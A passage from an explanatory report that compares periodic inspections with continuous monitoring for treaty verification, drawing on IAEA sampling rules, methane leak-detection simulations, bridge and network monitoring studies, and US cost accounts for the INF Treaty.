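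|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4 | $37,000 | 46% |
| 1% | 3.7 | $365,000 | 75% |
| 5% | 18 | $1.8 million | 91% |

If the inspectorate sets two independent sensors at the 5% level and sends a team only when both give an alarm, it gets about one false alarm a year and catches 83% of violations. This gives fewer false alarms and catches more violations than a single sensor at the 1% level, and it saves about $270,000 a year in visits. As with outages, the benefit shrinks if the same event, such as a thunderstorm or a passing forklift, disturbs both sensors.

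### A comparison from manufacturing

*Homogenization and Clustering as a Non-Statistical Methodology to Assess Multi-Parametrical Chain Problems* (Freiesleben and Guérin, 2015) compares imperfect monitoring with imperfect inspection on a production line. Products pass through a series of stages, and at each stage a fraction d of them becomes defective. The company can inspect the output of every stage and throw away the defective units it finds, monitor the process and correct faults before they cause defects, or do neither and sell all its output.

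In the model, inspection finds a share of the defects and monitoring prevents a share. Each stage has its own costs, defect rate and effectiveness, independent of the others, and each method affects only the stage where the company applies it. Freiesleben and Guérin compared the total cost per unit sold, including the cost of compensating customers who receive a defective product. To simplify the calculation, they replaced the different values at each stage with a uniform value that gives the same total.

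They then worked out how effective monitoring must be to match the unit cost of inspection, for every combination of defect rate and inspection effectiveness. Monitoring is cheaper whenever it exceeds this break-even level. In their example, with 50 stages and equal costs per stage for the two methods, the highest break-even level is about 48%, so monitoring that prevents more defects than that is cheaper than even perfect inspection. If inspection finds 80% of defects, monitoring needs to prevent at most 39%. Cutting the cost of a dissatisfied customer by 40% reduces this to 12%. Inspection is cheaper only if monitoring is relatively expensive and ineffective and defects are rare. When there are almost no defects, the cheapest policy is to use neither method.

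Monitoring does so well in this model mainly because it saves all the units that inspection would throw away. If 1% of units become defective at each of 50 stages, perfect inspection throws away about 40% of them, many after the company has paid for most of the work. The 48% threshold can't be applied to arms verification, because an inspector who finds a violation doesn't scrap the site's lawful output, and a camera at a treaty site records violations without correcting them.

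The idea of a threshold is still useful. For an inspectorate that could spend the same sum M on either method, and ignoring outages and false alarms, monitoring has the higher detection probability if

q > 1 − exp(−pMD/c).

At the hypothetical site, q must exceed 37% for seven-day violations, 86% for 30-day violations and 99.7% for 90-day violations. Violation duration has the same role here as the defect rate in the factory, and the threshold can get arbitrarily close to 100%.

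In Freiesleben and Guérin's example, improving monitoring can make it the better choice even if inspection is already very good, but improving inspection hardly matters once monitoring is very good. They concluded that past spending on inspection shouldn't stop a company from gradually switching to monitoring, and that switching from monitoring to inspection doesn't make sense. Their advice to ignore past spending applies to any inspectorate, but their argument against switching to inspection depends on the waste in their model and doesn't carry over to inspectorates.

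For verification, sunk costs mostly favor keeping instruments that are already in place. Suppose $1 million of the $3 million annual cost at the hypothetical site covers the purchase of the equipment. Once the inspectorate has bought the equipment and can't resell it, switching to visits would save only $2 million a year. The break-even duration for a 90% requirement then rises from 35 days to 53. For violations lasting between 35 and 53 days, the inspectorate should keep using the instruments if it already has them, but should not buy them otherwise.

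### Facility size

A bigger site costs more to verify, but how much more depends on the method. The cost of portal monitoring depends on the number of exits, and a warehouse with ten times the stock may still have only two gates. The cost of internal sensors rises with the number of items, or at least rooms, that they have to cover. The cost of a visit depends on how many items the team checks, which may be a small sample.

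Suppose a site has N items, the host has altered r of them, and inspectors check n chosen at random. Each altered item has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping the sample, so all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^r. To find at least one with probability P, the inspectors need about

n = N(1 − (1 − P)^(1/r))

checks. The IAEA uses this formula, rounding up. It is an approximation, but Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that an exact calculation never saves more than three checks in cases relevant to nuclear safeguards.

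If 1% of 100,000 items are altered, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding one. For a 50% chance, 70 checks are enough. The number barely depends on the size of the site as long as the altered share stays the same. But if a fixed number of altered items is enough to do harm, the sample has to grow with the site:

| Items at the site | Checks if 1% are altered | Checks if 10 items are altered |
|---|---|---|
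| 1,000 | 259 | 259 |
| 10,000 | 296 | 2,589 |
| 100,000 | 300 | 25,887 |

The column that applies depends on what the agreement forbids. A bomb takes a fixed amount of plutonium regardless of how much the plant holds, so the IAEA sets r by dividing that amount by the amount in each item.

These numbers can change which method is cheapest. Suppose portal monitoring costs $500,000 a year for each of four exits, internal sensors cost $100 a year per item, and a visit costs $50,000 plus $100 per item checked. The inspectorate makes ten visits a year and checks enough items on each to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If the visits must detect alteration of 1% of the items, they cost about $800,000 a year at a site with 100,000 items, compared with $2 million for the portals and $10 million for the sensors. At sites with fewer than about 8,000 items, the sensors are cheaper than the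 visits. If the visits must detect as few as ten altered items at the 100,000-item site, they cost more than $26 million a year, and both other methods are cheaper. Portals, however, detect only what passes through them, so they miss an item that the host alters and leaves in place.

The host can alter a few items a lot or many items a little. Suppose it wants to divert 8 kilograms of material from a store of 1,000 containers holding 2 kilograms each. If it empties four containers, inspectors must check 438 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them, but they can recognize an empty container with a quick check. If it takes 5% from each of 80 containers, inspectors need only 29 checks for the same chance, but each must be precise enough to detect a missing 100 grams. The IAEA plans for both strategies by dividing its sample among methods of different precision, so that it makes as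 few of the most precise measurements as possible.

The formula also assumes that every check is perfect and that all items are identical. If inspectors recognize only 80% of the altered items they examine, they need 374 checks instead of 300. Items usually differ to some extent, as Jaech and Donoho (1989) noted in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*. A violator who can pick the largest containers needs fewer of them, which makes r smaller and the necessary sample larger.

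The sample must also be spread across the site. Suppose the 100,000 items are in 1,000 racks of 100, and the 1,000 altered items fill ten of the racks. Checking all 300 items in three racks would be convenient but has only a 3% chance of finding an altered item, while checking one item in each of 300 racks has a 97% chance.

The IAEA's standard agreement limits inspection effort by facility size. At plants with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5%, the limit is 30√L person-days a year, or 450 if that is greater. L is the larger of the plant's inventory and its annual throughput, in a unit that weights material by type and enrichment. The limit is 600 person-days for a plant with an L of 400, and 1,200 for one four times as large. For most plants with less enriched uranium, the limit is 100 + 0.4L, which is almost proportional to L at large sites. For reactors and sealed stores, it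 is 50 person-days regardless of size.

### Stopping the sample or stopping the site

Sampling also reduces disruption. Suppose the 100,000 items are machines that together produce $1 million of output a day. If inspectors take 300 of them out of service for a day, the site loses $3,000 of output, compared with $1 million if they stop the whole site.

When that loss is included, a $100,000 visit costs $103,000 with the sample stopped, and the break-even duration for a 90% requirement rises from 35 days to 36. With the whole site stopped, the visit costs $1.1 million and the break-even duration is 385 days, so continuous monitoring is cheaper than nearly every alternative.

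The saving is smaller if the machines depend on each other. On an assembly line, stopping one machine can stop them all. Inspectors may also want to halt everything so that the host can't move items around during the check and show them the same good item twice. The IAEA can instead use seals or cameras to "freeze" material until someone has measured it. This usually costs far less than a shutdown, though the frozen items may be out of use for longer.

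### One budget, many sites

Suppose an inspectorate is responsible for 100 sites like the hypothetical one, with the same costs and p. Visits follow a Poisson process, and instruments detect 95% of violations. The table gives the average detection probability if a violation is equally likely at every site.

| Annual budget | Use of the money | 7-day violation | 90-day violation |
|---|---|---|---|
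| $30 million | 3 visits a year to every site | 4.5% | 45% |
| $30 million | Continuous monitoring of 10 sites | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| $300 million | 30 visits a year to every site | 37% | 99.7% |
| $300 million | Continuous monitoring of every site | 95% | 95% |

With $300 million, the choice depends on violation duration, as it does at a single site.

With $30 million, monitoring ten sites seems better for violations shorter than about 15 days, but its 9.5% chance of detection is an average of 95% at those ten sites and zero at the other 90. Cameras are hard to hide from people who work next to them, so a state or company that controls several of the sites can put the forbidden activity in a building without cameras, where the inspectorate will never find it. With three visits a year, every site has some risk of detection. Monitoring would achieve 9.5% against such an opponent only if hosts couldn't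 tell which sites had working instruments, for example because every site had the same sealed housing and most of the housings were empty.

*Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources* (McCann and Dahan, 2025) models how an inspector should divide tools, such as scanners and dog teams, among several locations when a smuggler chooses how to spread contraband across them. Each tool has its own detection rate, and each location can receive at most one tool. The best strategy sorts the locations into zones and rotates the tools at random so that every location within a zone has the same chance of detection. If five identical sites shared four tools with detection rates of 90%, 80%, 80% and 55%, random rotation would give each site a 61% chance of detection, whereas a fixed assignment would leave one site with no chance of detection.

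McCann and Dahan found that the best strategies for both sides in their game don't depend on how good the tools are, so the inspector gains nothing by keeping detection rates secret. The inspector does have to keep secret where each tool will be tomorrow, which favors visits and portable equipment over fixed instruments when the budget can't cover every site. They also calculated which tools to buy under a cost limit before the game begins. In their case study of US seaports, better information about drug shipments would let inspectors seize up to $20 million more in drugs a year in California, and $7 million more in Florida. For an inspectorate that can afford only three visits per site, better information about where to go may be worth more than a fourth visit.

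The gain from a violation also differs between sites. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2003), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, asked how to distribute a fixed amount of inspection over several independent parties, and how much is needed to deter all of them. Under the deterrence rule from the previous section, if the gain from a violation accumulates steadily, each site needs more than g/(pγ) visits a year, where g is the annual gain and γ the penalty. Suppose a violation would bring $20 million a year at ten of the sites and $2 million at the other 90, with a penalty of $10 million at all of them. The threshold is then 2.5 visits a year at each of the ten high-gain sites and one every four years at each of the others. The total is just under 48 visits a year, or $4.75 million. Giving every site 2.5 visits a year would cost $25 million and deter no more violations.

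### Combining instruments and visits

An inspectorate can also use both methods at the same site. If instruments catch a violation with probability P1, visits catch it with probability P2, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one of them catches it is

1 − (1 − P1)(1 − P2).

Wang's thesis uses the same formula for several monitoring systems on one machine. If instruments catch 95% of violations, adding ten visits a year to the hypothetical site, at a cost of $1 million, raises detection of 90-day violations from 95% to 99.3%, but detection of seven-day violations only to 95.7%.

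Combining instruments with visits is most useful for violations of medium length. Suppose a simpler set of instruments costs $500,000 a year and catches 60% of violations. For a 90% chance of catching a 30-day violation, visits alone would cost $3.5 million a year, the full monitoring system $3 million, and the simpler instruments with 21 visits $2.6 million. For seven-day violations, the simpler instruments would need to be combined with 90 visits, and the full system is much cheaper. For 90-day violations, 12 visits without instruments are enough.

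The formula fails when the same cause defeats both methods. A false floor may hide a room from both cameras and inspectors, and a host who knows the dates of visits can wait for a monitoring outage that falls between them. In the worst case, the other method catches nothing that the better method misses, so the combined probability of detection is that of the better method alone. For the 90-day violation, it would be 95% instead of 99.3%. An inspectorate should therefore check for causes that could defeat both methods before it multiplies their small chances of failure.

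Coordination can also make the combination better than the formula predicts. For example, visits triggered by outages happen when the instruments are least useful, so they are more useful to the inspectorate than visits at random times. Instruments can also make visits cheaper. If a seal or camera shows that nobody has touched a store since the last visit, inspectors don't have to measure everything in it again. The IAEA often uses two such measures together on material that is difficult to verify, to reduce the need for remeasurement. *Incorporating monitoring technology and on-site inspections into an n-person inspection game* (Deutsch, Goldberg and Perlman) models this effect for an environmental regulator with a limited budget and several factories that have a reason to pollute. The regulator first decides whether to buy monitoring technology, which can make its later inspections more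 efficient, and then chooses how to inspect. In the terms used here, the purchase can raise p or lower c, so comparing M with the cost of visits at their old price would undervalue the instruments.

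## Simulation studies: gas leaks, structures and computer networks

The formulas so far give every violation the same duration and every visit the same chance, p, of finding it, but leaks from a gas field don't fit those assumptions. They range in size from a trickle at a loose valve to the outflow from a tank hatch left open. Some stop and start, and finding a leak doesn't end it until a crew makes the repair. The chance of finding one depends on its size, the wind and where the inspector stands. *Impact of survey frequency on emissions mitigation at oil and gas sites* (Ravikumar and Lyon, 2018) reports that the smallest leak an infrared camera can detect is almost a hundred times larger at 50 feet than at 5 feet.

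Using an average leak in the formula doesn't help, because a few huge leaks dominate the total. In *Sampling variability under extreme skewness*, Daniels and Hammerling drew repeated samples from emission data for six US oil and gas basins. In the Denver-Julesburg basin, 95% of samples of 200 sites gave averages between 40% below and 210% above the true average. Nearly three-quarters of the samples gave averages that were too low, because they missed the rare huge leaks.

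Researchers therefore simulate both the leaks and a leak detection program, then calculate how much gas escapes. These simulations are most developed for methane, the main component of natural gas and a powerful greenhouse gas.

### How FEAST works

Kemp, Ravikumar and Brandt (2016), in *Comparing natural gas leakage detection technologies*, introduced the Fugitive Emissions Abatement Simulation Toolkit (FEAST), an open-source model of a gas field. At any moment, each valve, connector or other component in the field is either leaking or sound. A run has five steps:

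1. FEAST gives each well about two leaks and draws their sizes from 2,126 leaks that surveyors found at 1,138 wells in Fort Worth, Texas.
2. At each time step, every sound component has a small chance of starting to leak. This chance is the expected growth in leakage per well, divided by the number of components per well and by the average leak size. At the default rate, a year without repairs would add about 8 kilograms of methane a day to each well's leakage.
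3. FEAST draws the wind from weather records, calculates how the gas spreads, and checks whether the program would detect each leak. For a fixed detector, the concentration where it stands must exceed a threshold. For an infrared camera, the plume must show up in at least 10% of the pixels.
4. Detected leaks become sound again, at a repair cost drawn from a list of more than 1,600 real leaks. Routine maintenance also removes some leaks, as it would without any program.
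5. At the end, FEAST subtracts the total leakage from that of a run with routine maintenance only. The difference is the emissions avoided, and dividing the program's net cost by it gives a cost per ton.

Kemp and colleagues compared four programs over ten simulated years, with 100 runs of each. Two were surveys on foot every 100 days, one with a gas probe held to each component and the other with an infrared camera. The third was a drone with an infrared camera, flying every 14 days, and the fourth was a set of four fixed detectors at every well. All except the probe survey usually paid for themselves through the gas they saved, even without counting the climate benefit. The drone did best under most assumptions but was also the most speculative.

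Kemp and colleagues concluded that cheap detectors do not necessarily make detection cheap. The drone system cost $193,000 and a fixed detector $500, but one drone can serve hundreds or thousands of wells, while every well needs its own detectors. Shared among 1,000 wells, the drone costs $193 per well, compared with $2,000 for four detectors.

The fixed detectors were also slower in practice. Crews responded to their alarms only every 50 days, so even a leak detected immediately went unrepaired for an average of 25 days. The drone passed every 14 days, so its first chance to find a new leak came an average of a week after the leak began.

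The largest uncertainty was how fast new leaks appear. Kemp and colleagues estimated this rate from two data sets, and the two estimates differed by a factor of two. The equivalent quantity in the formulas is the violation rate ν, and an inspectorate for a new treaty would have even less data for estimating it.

### Sensitivity and frequency

A leak detection program can survey infrequently with a sensitive instrument or more often with a less sensitive one. In an example on the toolkit's home page, EEMDL's *Fugitive Emissions Abatement Simulation Toolkit (FEAST)*, both approaches halve emissions. Surveying every component twice a year with an instrument that detects leaks above about 7 kilograms a day costs about $15 to $30 per ton of carbon dioxide equivalent (the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect as the methane). Surveying whole sites four times a year with an instrument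 that detects only leaks above about 70 kilograms a day costs less than $15 per ton.

The less sensitive instrument can compete because most of the gas comes from large leaks, and finding those sooner makes up for missing the small ones. The operator also saves the cost of repairing leaks that release little gas.

More frequent inspection has diminishing returns. Ravikumar and Lyon used FEAST to simulate camera surveys at gas wells, using EPA's cost assumptions from an earlier methane rule. One survey a year cut emissions by about 32%, and two cut them by about 54%. After subtracting the value of the recovered gas, one survey cost $298 per short ton of methane avoided and two cost $346 per ton. From the same figures, each additional ton avoided by the second survey cost $444. EPA itself had estimated slightly larger reductions, of 40% and 60%, but also higher costs, mainly because it assumed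 that 1.18% of components leak, whereas the Fort Worth survey had found only 0.175%.

### Fixed sensors against surveys

*Evaluation of Emerging Methane Detection Methods* (2021) tests continuous monitoring more directly. The Gas Technology Institute (GTI) carried out the study for the Environmental Defense Fund, with data from several gas producers. It used a different simulator, LDAR-Sim, which also creates leaks at random and follows them until they are repaired. GTI ran each program 40 times, and each run covered 500 sites for five years.

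| Program | Smallest detectable leak, kg per hour | Checks a year | Price per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld infrared camera | 0.05 | 4 | $500 a survey |
| Drone | 5 | 6 | $650 a survey |
| Aircraft, most sensitive | 1 | 6 | $300 a survey |
| Aircraft, medium | 5 | 6 | $200 a survey |
| Aircraft, least sensitive | 20 | 6 | $100 a survey |
| Fixed sensors, basic | 10 | 365 | $1,000, then $10 a day |
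| Fixed sensors, sensitive | 0.05 | 365 | $4,000, then $18 a day |

Every program except the handheld camera program also included one camera survey a year and a follow-up camera visit when the first instrument detected something. A new leak appeared at each site about every five months, and repairs took 15 days. An undetected leak lasted a year.

The sensitive fixed sensors cut emissions most in all three settings GTI tried: ordinary production sites, compressor stations with very large leaks, and production sites with small leaks. They also had the highest cost per ton at both kinds of production site. At $18 a day, they cost $6,570 a year to run, more than three times the price of four camera surveys, and they triggered many follow-up visits. At the compressor stations, the two fixed-sensor programs were again the most expensive, but every program's cost per ton was about a hundredth of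 that at ordinary sites because there was much more gas to save.

The cheapest method per ton varied by type of site. At the compressor stations it was the least sensitive aircraft. At sites with small leaks it was the handheld camera, because the aircraft missed nearly all the leaks. In the program with the least sensitive aircraft, 98% of the reduction at these sites came from the one annual camera survey. For ordinary sites, GTI's detailed results favor the most sensitive aircraft, although GTI concludes that the least sensitive one is the cheapest overall.

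GTI's inputs also show how much the benefit of constant monitoring depends on repair speed. If quarterly surveys found every leak, the average leak would last 46 days until discovery and 15 more until repair, for a total of 61 days instead of 365, a reduction of 83%. Perfect daily checks would shorten the total to between 15 and 16 days, a reduction of 96%. Nearly all the remaining leakage would then occur while the site waited for a crew. If repairs took one day instead of 15, the remaining leakage would fall by 90% under daily checks but by only 23% under quarterly surveys. An inspectorate that buys instruments but can't respond quickly therefore wastes much of their advantage.

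GTI revised the paper about six weeks after publication to stress that its programs were hypothetical and didn't represent any product on the market. The paper also left out intermittent leaks, where continuous monitoring should help most. In one of its real data sets, covering 2,200 hours at a site in the Permian Basin, emissions varied so much that an inspector who came when they were low might have found nothing.

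### When the wind blows the wrong way

A fixed methane sensor usually samples the air at one point, so it detects a leak only if the wind carries the gas to it. In 91 hours of GTI's field data, one monitor detected gas mostly when the wind came from the west or west-southwest. Rashid, Zielinski and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace-Constrained Continuous Methane Leak Monitoring and Optimal Sensor Placement*, point out that an absence of readings may mean either no leak or an unfavorable wind. Their method for locating leaks discards data from winds above 12 meters a second, because turbulence breaks up the plume. They choose sensor positions by testing them against many possible wind patterns.

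Such blind time acts like the outages in the previous section, except that the equipment reports that it is working normally. Suppose the wind reaches a sensor on one day in four, independently of the day before. The sensor then has a 25% chance of detecting a leak that lasts a day, 87% for a week and more than 99.9% for a month. The wind delays detection of long leaks by only a few days, but for short leaks the "continuous" sensor is more like random inspections about twice a week. GTI assumed that its sensitive sensors had full coverage every day, so its results for them are optimistic.

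### The equivalence test in the US methane rule

EPA had to decide when a new technology was as good as the surveys it already required. Its methane rule, which it published in March 2024, requires a camera survey every quarter at larger well sites and at compressor stations, or a slower check with a probe. As Jenks, Dobie and Leahy (2023), in *EPA's Final Methane Rule*, explain, operators may instead screen sites from the air or with other remote instruments, as long as the screening is frequent enough for the instrument's sensitivity. EPA used FEAST to work out the combinations:

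| Screening frequency | Detection threshold required, kg per hour | Threshold if the operator adds one camera survey a year |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 1 (3 for the first two years) | – |
| Every two months | 2 | 10 |
| Monthly | 5 | 15 |

EPA considered allowing a threshold of 30 kilograms an hour for monthly screening combined with an annual camera survey. It dropped this option after finding that the camera survey accounted for most of the modeled emission reductions, much as in GTI's simulation. EPA also ran the model with maximum detection probabilities of 70%, 90% and 100% for the camera, and the results changed little.

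Under separate requirements, continuous systems must be able to detect 0.4 kilograms an hour, produce a valid emission rate at least once in every 12-hour block, send their data at least daily and work more than 90% of the time. Stations that monitor for nuclear explosions have a much stricter availability requirement of 98%. The operator first measures the site's normal emissions. It must investigate if average emissions exceed this baseline by 21 kilograms an hour over seven days or by 1.6 kilograms an hour over 90 days. Sites with only wellheads have lower limits.

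These averages determine how quickly a continuous system leads to action. At a site that otherwise emits exactly its baseline, a steady leak of 100 kilograms an hour would exceed the 90-day limit after a day and a half, one of 10 after about two weeks, and one of 2 after 72 days. In each case, about 3.5 metric tons of methane would have leaked by then. The seven-day limit corresponds to almost the same amount, so the rule in effect allows a site to lose about that much gas within either period before it must act. A leak of 1.5 kilograms an hour would never exceed either limit, although the sensors must be able to detect much smaller leaks. EPA accepted this delay in return for fewer investigations of normal fluctuations.

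Both tests miss short releases. A leak of 90 kilograms an hour that lasted one day would raise the seven-day average by 13 kilograms an hour and the 90-day average by 1, which wouldn't trigger an investigation. A quarterly survey would have about a 1% chance of taking place that day. EPA left intermittent events out of its FEAST model, partly because it had little data on them and partly because the rule dealt with the largest ones separately. Under EPA's "super-emitter" program, certified third parties use remote sensing to look for releases of at least 100 kilograms an hour, and operators must investigate those that EPA passes on to them. Studies that EPA cites attribute almost half of the industry's methane emissions to large, irregular events.

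That part of the rule may not survive. EPA announced a full reconsideration on March 12, 2025 (EPA, 2026). Its April 2026 revision lets operators of certain flares show compliance by sampling instead of monitoring continuously, and Harvard EELP (2026) judged the revision less stringent than the original proposal. The rule was still in force in August, but according to GableLaw's *Clean Air Act Pulse Check* (2026), EPA had extended many compliance deadlines to January 22, 2027. On October 27, EPA proposed a second, larger set of changes. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says these would end the super-emitter program and create new categories of well site with their own standards. Simon and Siegler (2026), in *Trump administration wants to remove regulations on a super planet-heating gas*, describe the proposal as an attempt to undo the 2024 rule. If EPA ends the super-emitter program but keeps the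 table of equivalent methods, the table will rest on a model that omits intermittent events, and nothing else in the rule will be designed to detect the largest of them.

### Monitoring a bridge

Sensors on a bridge can record its vibrations, which change as the structure weakens. Kamariotis, Chatzi and Straub (2022), in *A framework for quantifying the value of vibration-based structural health monitoring*, define the value of such a system as

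expected life-cycle cost with visual inspections only − expected life-cycle cost with monitoring and inspections.

Life-cycle cost here includes inspections, repairs and the cost of failure multiplied by its probability, all discounted to the present. It excludes the price of the monitoring system, so the system is worth buying only if it costs less over the life of the bridge than it saves in life-cycle cost.

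Kamariotis and colleagues simulated a two-span bridge for 50 years while water gradually washed away the ground under its middle support. Floods or other shocks sometimes caused sudden damage. An inspection cost €20,000, a repair €600,000 and a collapse €50 million, with a discount rate of 2%. Without monitoring, inspectors came every five years and whenever the estimated risk of failure passed a threshold. With monitoring, 12 vibration sensors updated the estimate continuously and the owner canceled the five-yearly inspections. Temperature also changes the stiffness of concrete, so the model had to separate this effect from damage. Each result below is an average over 1,000 simulated bridge lifetimes. The last column converts this average to a constant annual sum, using the annuity factor at 2%.

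| Case | Value of monitoring | Most the system could cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden damage from floods, which the owner notices | €111,000 | €3,500 |
| Sudden damage that the owner doesn't notice | €142,000 | €4,500 |
| Floods that close the bridge until an inspection a week later | €1.34 million | €43,000 |
| As in the first case, but with a stricter safety limit | €77,000 | €2,500 |

In the first case, most of the value comes from canceling inspections. One simulated bridge had no floods and needed no repairs, and monitoring saved its owner €113,000, exactly the discounted cost of the nine routine inspections. An owner who didn't trust the sensors enough to cancel those inspections would have saved nothing on that bridge.

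Monitoring is more valuable when damage is sudden and hidden, because without it nobody knows to send an inspector. In one simulated lifetime with such damage, the owner repaired the bridge in year 36 with monitoring and in year 38 without it. But the first two cases differ by only €31,000. Avoiding disruption matters far more, because closing the bridge costs €150,000 a day and an owner with sensor data can often keep it open during the week before inspectors arrive. The equivalent for an inspectorate would be a camera that lets a factory keep running while it waits for a visit.

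These values are upper limits in some respects, because the simulated sensors never fail and the owner trusts them completely. But Kamariotis and colleagues modeled damage to only one part of the bridge and used decision thresholds designed for inspections alone, both of which tend to lower the estimated value of monitoring.

### Searching a computer network

Computer security teams can inspect a network periodically for intruders, which is called a "threat hunt", or monitor it continuously with software that sends alerts in real time. Iannacone and Bridges (2019), in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, simulated both approaches to test the scoring rules for a competition run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency.

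Iannacone and Bridges simulated an hour with 0, 4, 8 or 12 attacks at random times and ran every scenario 1,000 times. Investigating an alert cost $80, cleaning up after a detected attack cost $400, and moving data to the detection software cost $150 per megabyte. The harm from an attack rose along an S-shaped curve toward $14,800 and reached half of that after five minutes.

One study of attacks on computer networks compared periodic searches every ten or 30 minutes with four real-time detectors that differed in speed and in how much data they used. The detector with the lowest total cost used little data and found each attack after a minute and a half. With 12 attacks, it cost $11,010 an hour. A detector that took only 15 seconds but used more data cost $12,260, because its extra speed prevented little harm: attacks did negligible damage in the first minute or so. Searching every ten minutes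 cost several times as much. If the attacks are spread evenly over the hour, the published inputs give a total of about $87,000 for these searches, of which some $77,000 is harm from the attacks.

Searches run every ten minutes found 86% of attacks and those run every 30 minutes found 76%, compared with 97% to 100% for the real-time detectors. Detection rates differed much less than costs, and the difference in cost came mainly from delay.

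However, the periodic searches had an artificial handicap. Each one raised all 16 possible types of alert, regardless of what was happening, because Iannacone and Bridges wanted to confirm that competitors couldn't win by sending alerts blindly. Even with no attacks, ten-minute searches therefore cost $6,400 an hour in investigations, while the cheaper real-time detectors cost $1,150. A competent human search would raise fewer false alarms, but it would also have labor costs, which the simulation left out.

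The result also depends on how fast the attacks do harm. In the same paper, Iannacone and Bridges fitted a curve of the same shape to industry figures for real data breaches, which companies took an average of 197 days to identify. On that curve, a breach costs about $3.1 million if stopped after 197 days, but only about $150,000 if stopped after 60. A reliable search every two months would therefore prevent most of the harm. The early part of the curve is little more than a guess, because the curve is based on just two averages, both for breaches that lasted more than six months. But it illustrates, as the break-even formula does, that slower attacks allow more time between searches. Two months may be short enough for an attack that takes half a year, while even ten minutes is too long for one that succeeds in five.

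### Violators who respond to the program

The events in these simulations begin at random, whatever the inspectors do, as in the maintenance models. But a computer intruder, or a state or company that breaks an agreement, may plan the whole violation around the inspection program.

A detection threshold of 70 kilograms a day works well for accidental leaks because the largest ones release most of the gas, but a deliberate violator can keep each release below the threshold. If monthly screening detected every release above 5 kilograms an hour and none below it, an operator could release 4.9 kilograms an hour all year, or 43 metric tons, without detection. An accidental leak of 10 kilograms an hour would release less than 4 metric tons on average before the next screening detected it. An inspectorate that faces deliberate violations should therefore set its threshold by the smallest violation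 that matters, as the IAEA does with nuclear material, rather than by the size of a typical accident.

A host can also evade detection by timing its emissions. It can track the wind and release gas only when the wind blows away from the sensors. If it can pause at will, the 87% chance of detecting a week-long leak falls to almost nothing. A host who knows that alarms depend on 90-day averages can make a one-day release every three months. It could also keep emissions high while the inspectorate measures the baseline, so that later violations look normal.

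The other difference is whether the monitored party cooperates with monitoring. A gas company can sell the methane it saves, and a bridge owner wants to know about damage, so both have reasons to maintain the sensors and act on their readings. A violator has reasons not to, so an inspectorate must pay for tamper protection and independent follow-up, which these simulations leave out.

The findings about logistics should carry over better, because they don't depend on anyone's motives. Portable equipment is cheaper per site when many sites share it, and fixed sensors lose much of their advantage if nobody responds promptly. The super-emitter program's certified observers work from outside the site, so an uncooperative operator can't delay them at the gate.

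## Government cost accounts: missile treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union used visits and continuous monitoring to check compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and the US government estimated the cost of both. The two countries signed the treaty in December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each side had three years to destroy its banned missiles and had to let the other check that it wasn't hiding any or making more.

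### Quota inspections and portals

Each country could make short-notice visits, called quota inspections, up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 times a year for the next five and 10 times a year for the last five. A team of ten flew to the other country, chose a site from its list of declared missile sites and had to give only about nine hours' notice of its choice.

Each country could also station up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one missile plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. The US inspectors went to Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city near the Ural Mountains, and the Soviet inspectors went to a rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah.

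Harahan's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, explains why Votkinsk needed continuous monitoring. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles left in similar railcars, inside canisters of similar size and weight, and their first stages looked alike. But the second stage was 2.87 meters long in the SS-20 and 3.07 meters in the SS-25, and the inspectors had to detect that 20-centimeter difference without entering the plant. They patrolled its 4.7-kilometer perimeter and measured every railcar big enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year they could choose a canister and look inside.

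The eight canisters opened were a small random sample. If the plant had shipped 80 missiles a year (an invented figure) and eight of them were SS-20s, the openings would have had a 59% chance of exposing at least one SS-20. If only one of the 80 were an SS-20, the chance would have been 10%. The United States relied on CargoScan for all the other canisters. This X-ray machine measured the second stage through the canister wall and cost about $40 million, including research and development.

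CargoScan didn't start work until late March 1990, almost 21 months after the first inspectors arrived. Construction and approvals took up most of that time, and a dispute over scanning took up the last month. On March 1, a missile railcar left the plant and the US team asked to scan it. Soviet officials had not yet accepted the machine's procedures, so the car stood in a shed under constant watch until March 9, when the Soviets moved it out unscanned. The US team was able to look inside its canister. Two more cars then left without a scan, the US Secretary of State protested, and experts from both countries flew to Votkinsk to settle the matter. As at the test-ban stations, a disagreement with the host caused a gap in monitoring that on-site technicians could not fix.

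The Soviet inspectors at Magna used only a tape measure and a fixed measuring rod. The treaty entitled them to install an X-ray machine, but they chose not to. Their task was easier because the plant had stopped making motors for the banned Pershing II missile and was shipping nothing similar. The cost of a portal therefore depends heavily on how closely the banned item resembles a permitted one.

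### How the Budget Office built its figures

The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) used the INF Treaty to estimate what five pending arms agreements would cost. All its figures are ranges in 1990 dollars, based on interviews with officials and, where possible, on experience with INF inspections. They cover the full economic cost, roughly what a private contractor would charge for the same work, including the use of aircraft and staff the government already had.

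A member of the armed forces cost $250 a day and a contractor $500, including benefits and allowances. The office counted two working days for each day of inspection, to allow for preparation, debriefing and rest. Ten military inspectors on a seven-day visit therefore cost $35,000. Transit added $12,000 to $80,000, including wear on the aircraft. A single long flight reduced a transport plane's value by $10,000 to $20,000.

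A quota inspection at a Soviet or Warsaw Pact base cost between $22,000 and $115,000. The lower figure is for a two-day visit by a team that makes several inspections on one trip, as the office expected under later treaties. Most INF inspections took the full seven days and so cost at least about $47,000.

At Votkinsk, teams of about 30 people rotated every three weeks. Each rotation cost $600,000 to $700,000 in labor and $45,000 to $80,000 in transit. Roughly 15 rotations a year cost between $10 million and $12 million, so labor and travel made up most of the cost of running the portal.

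| Cost to the United States, in millions of 1990 dollars | Inspecting the Soviet side | Hosting Soviet inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the portal | 45–50 | 105–110 |
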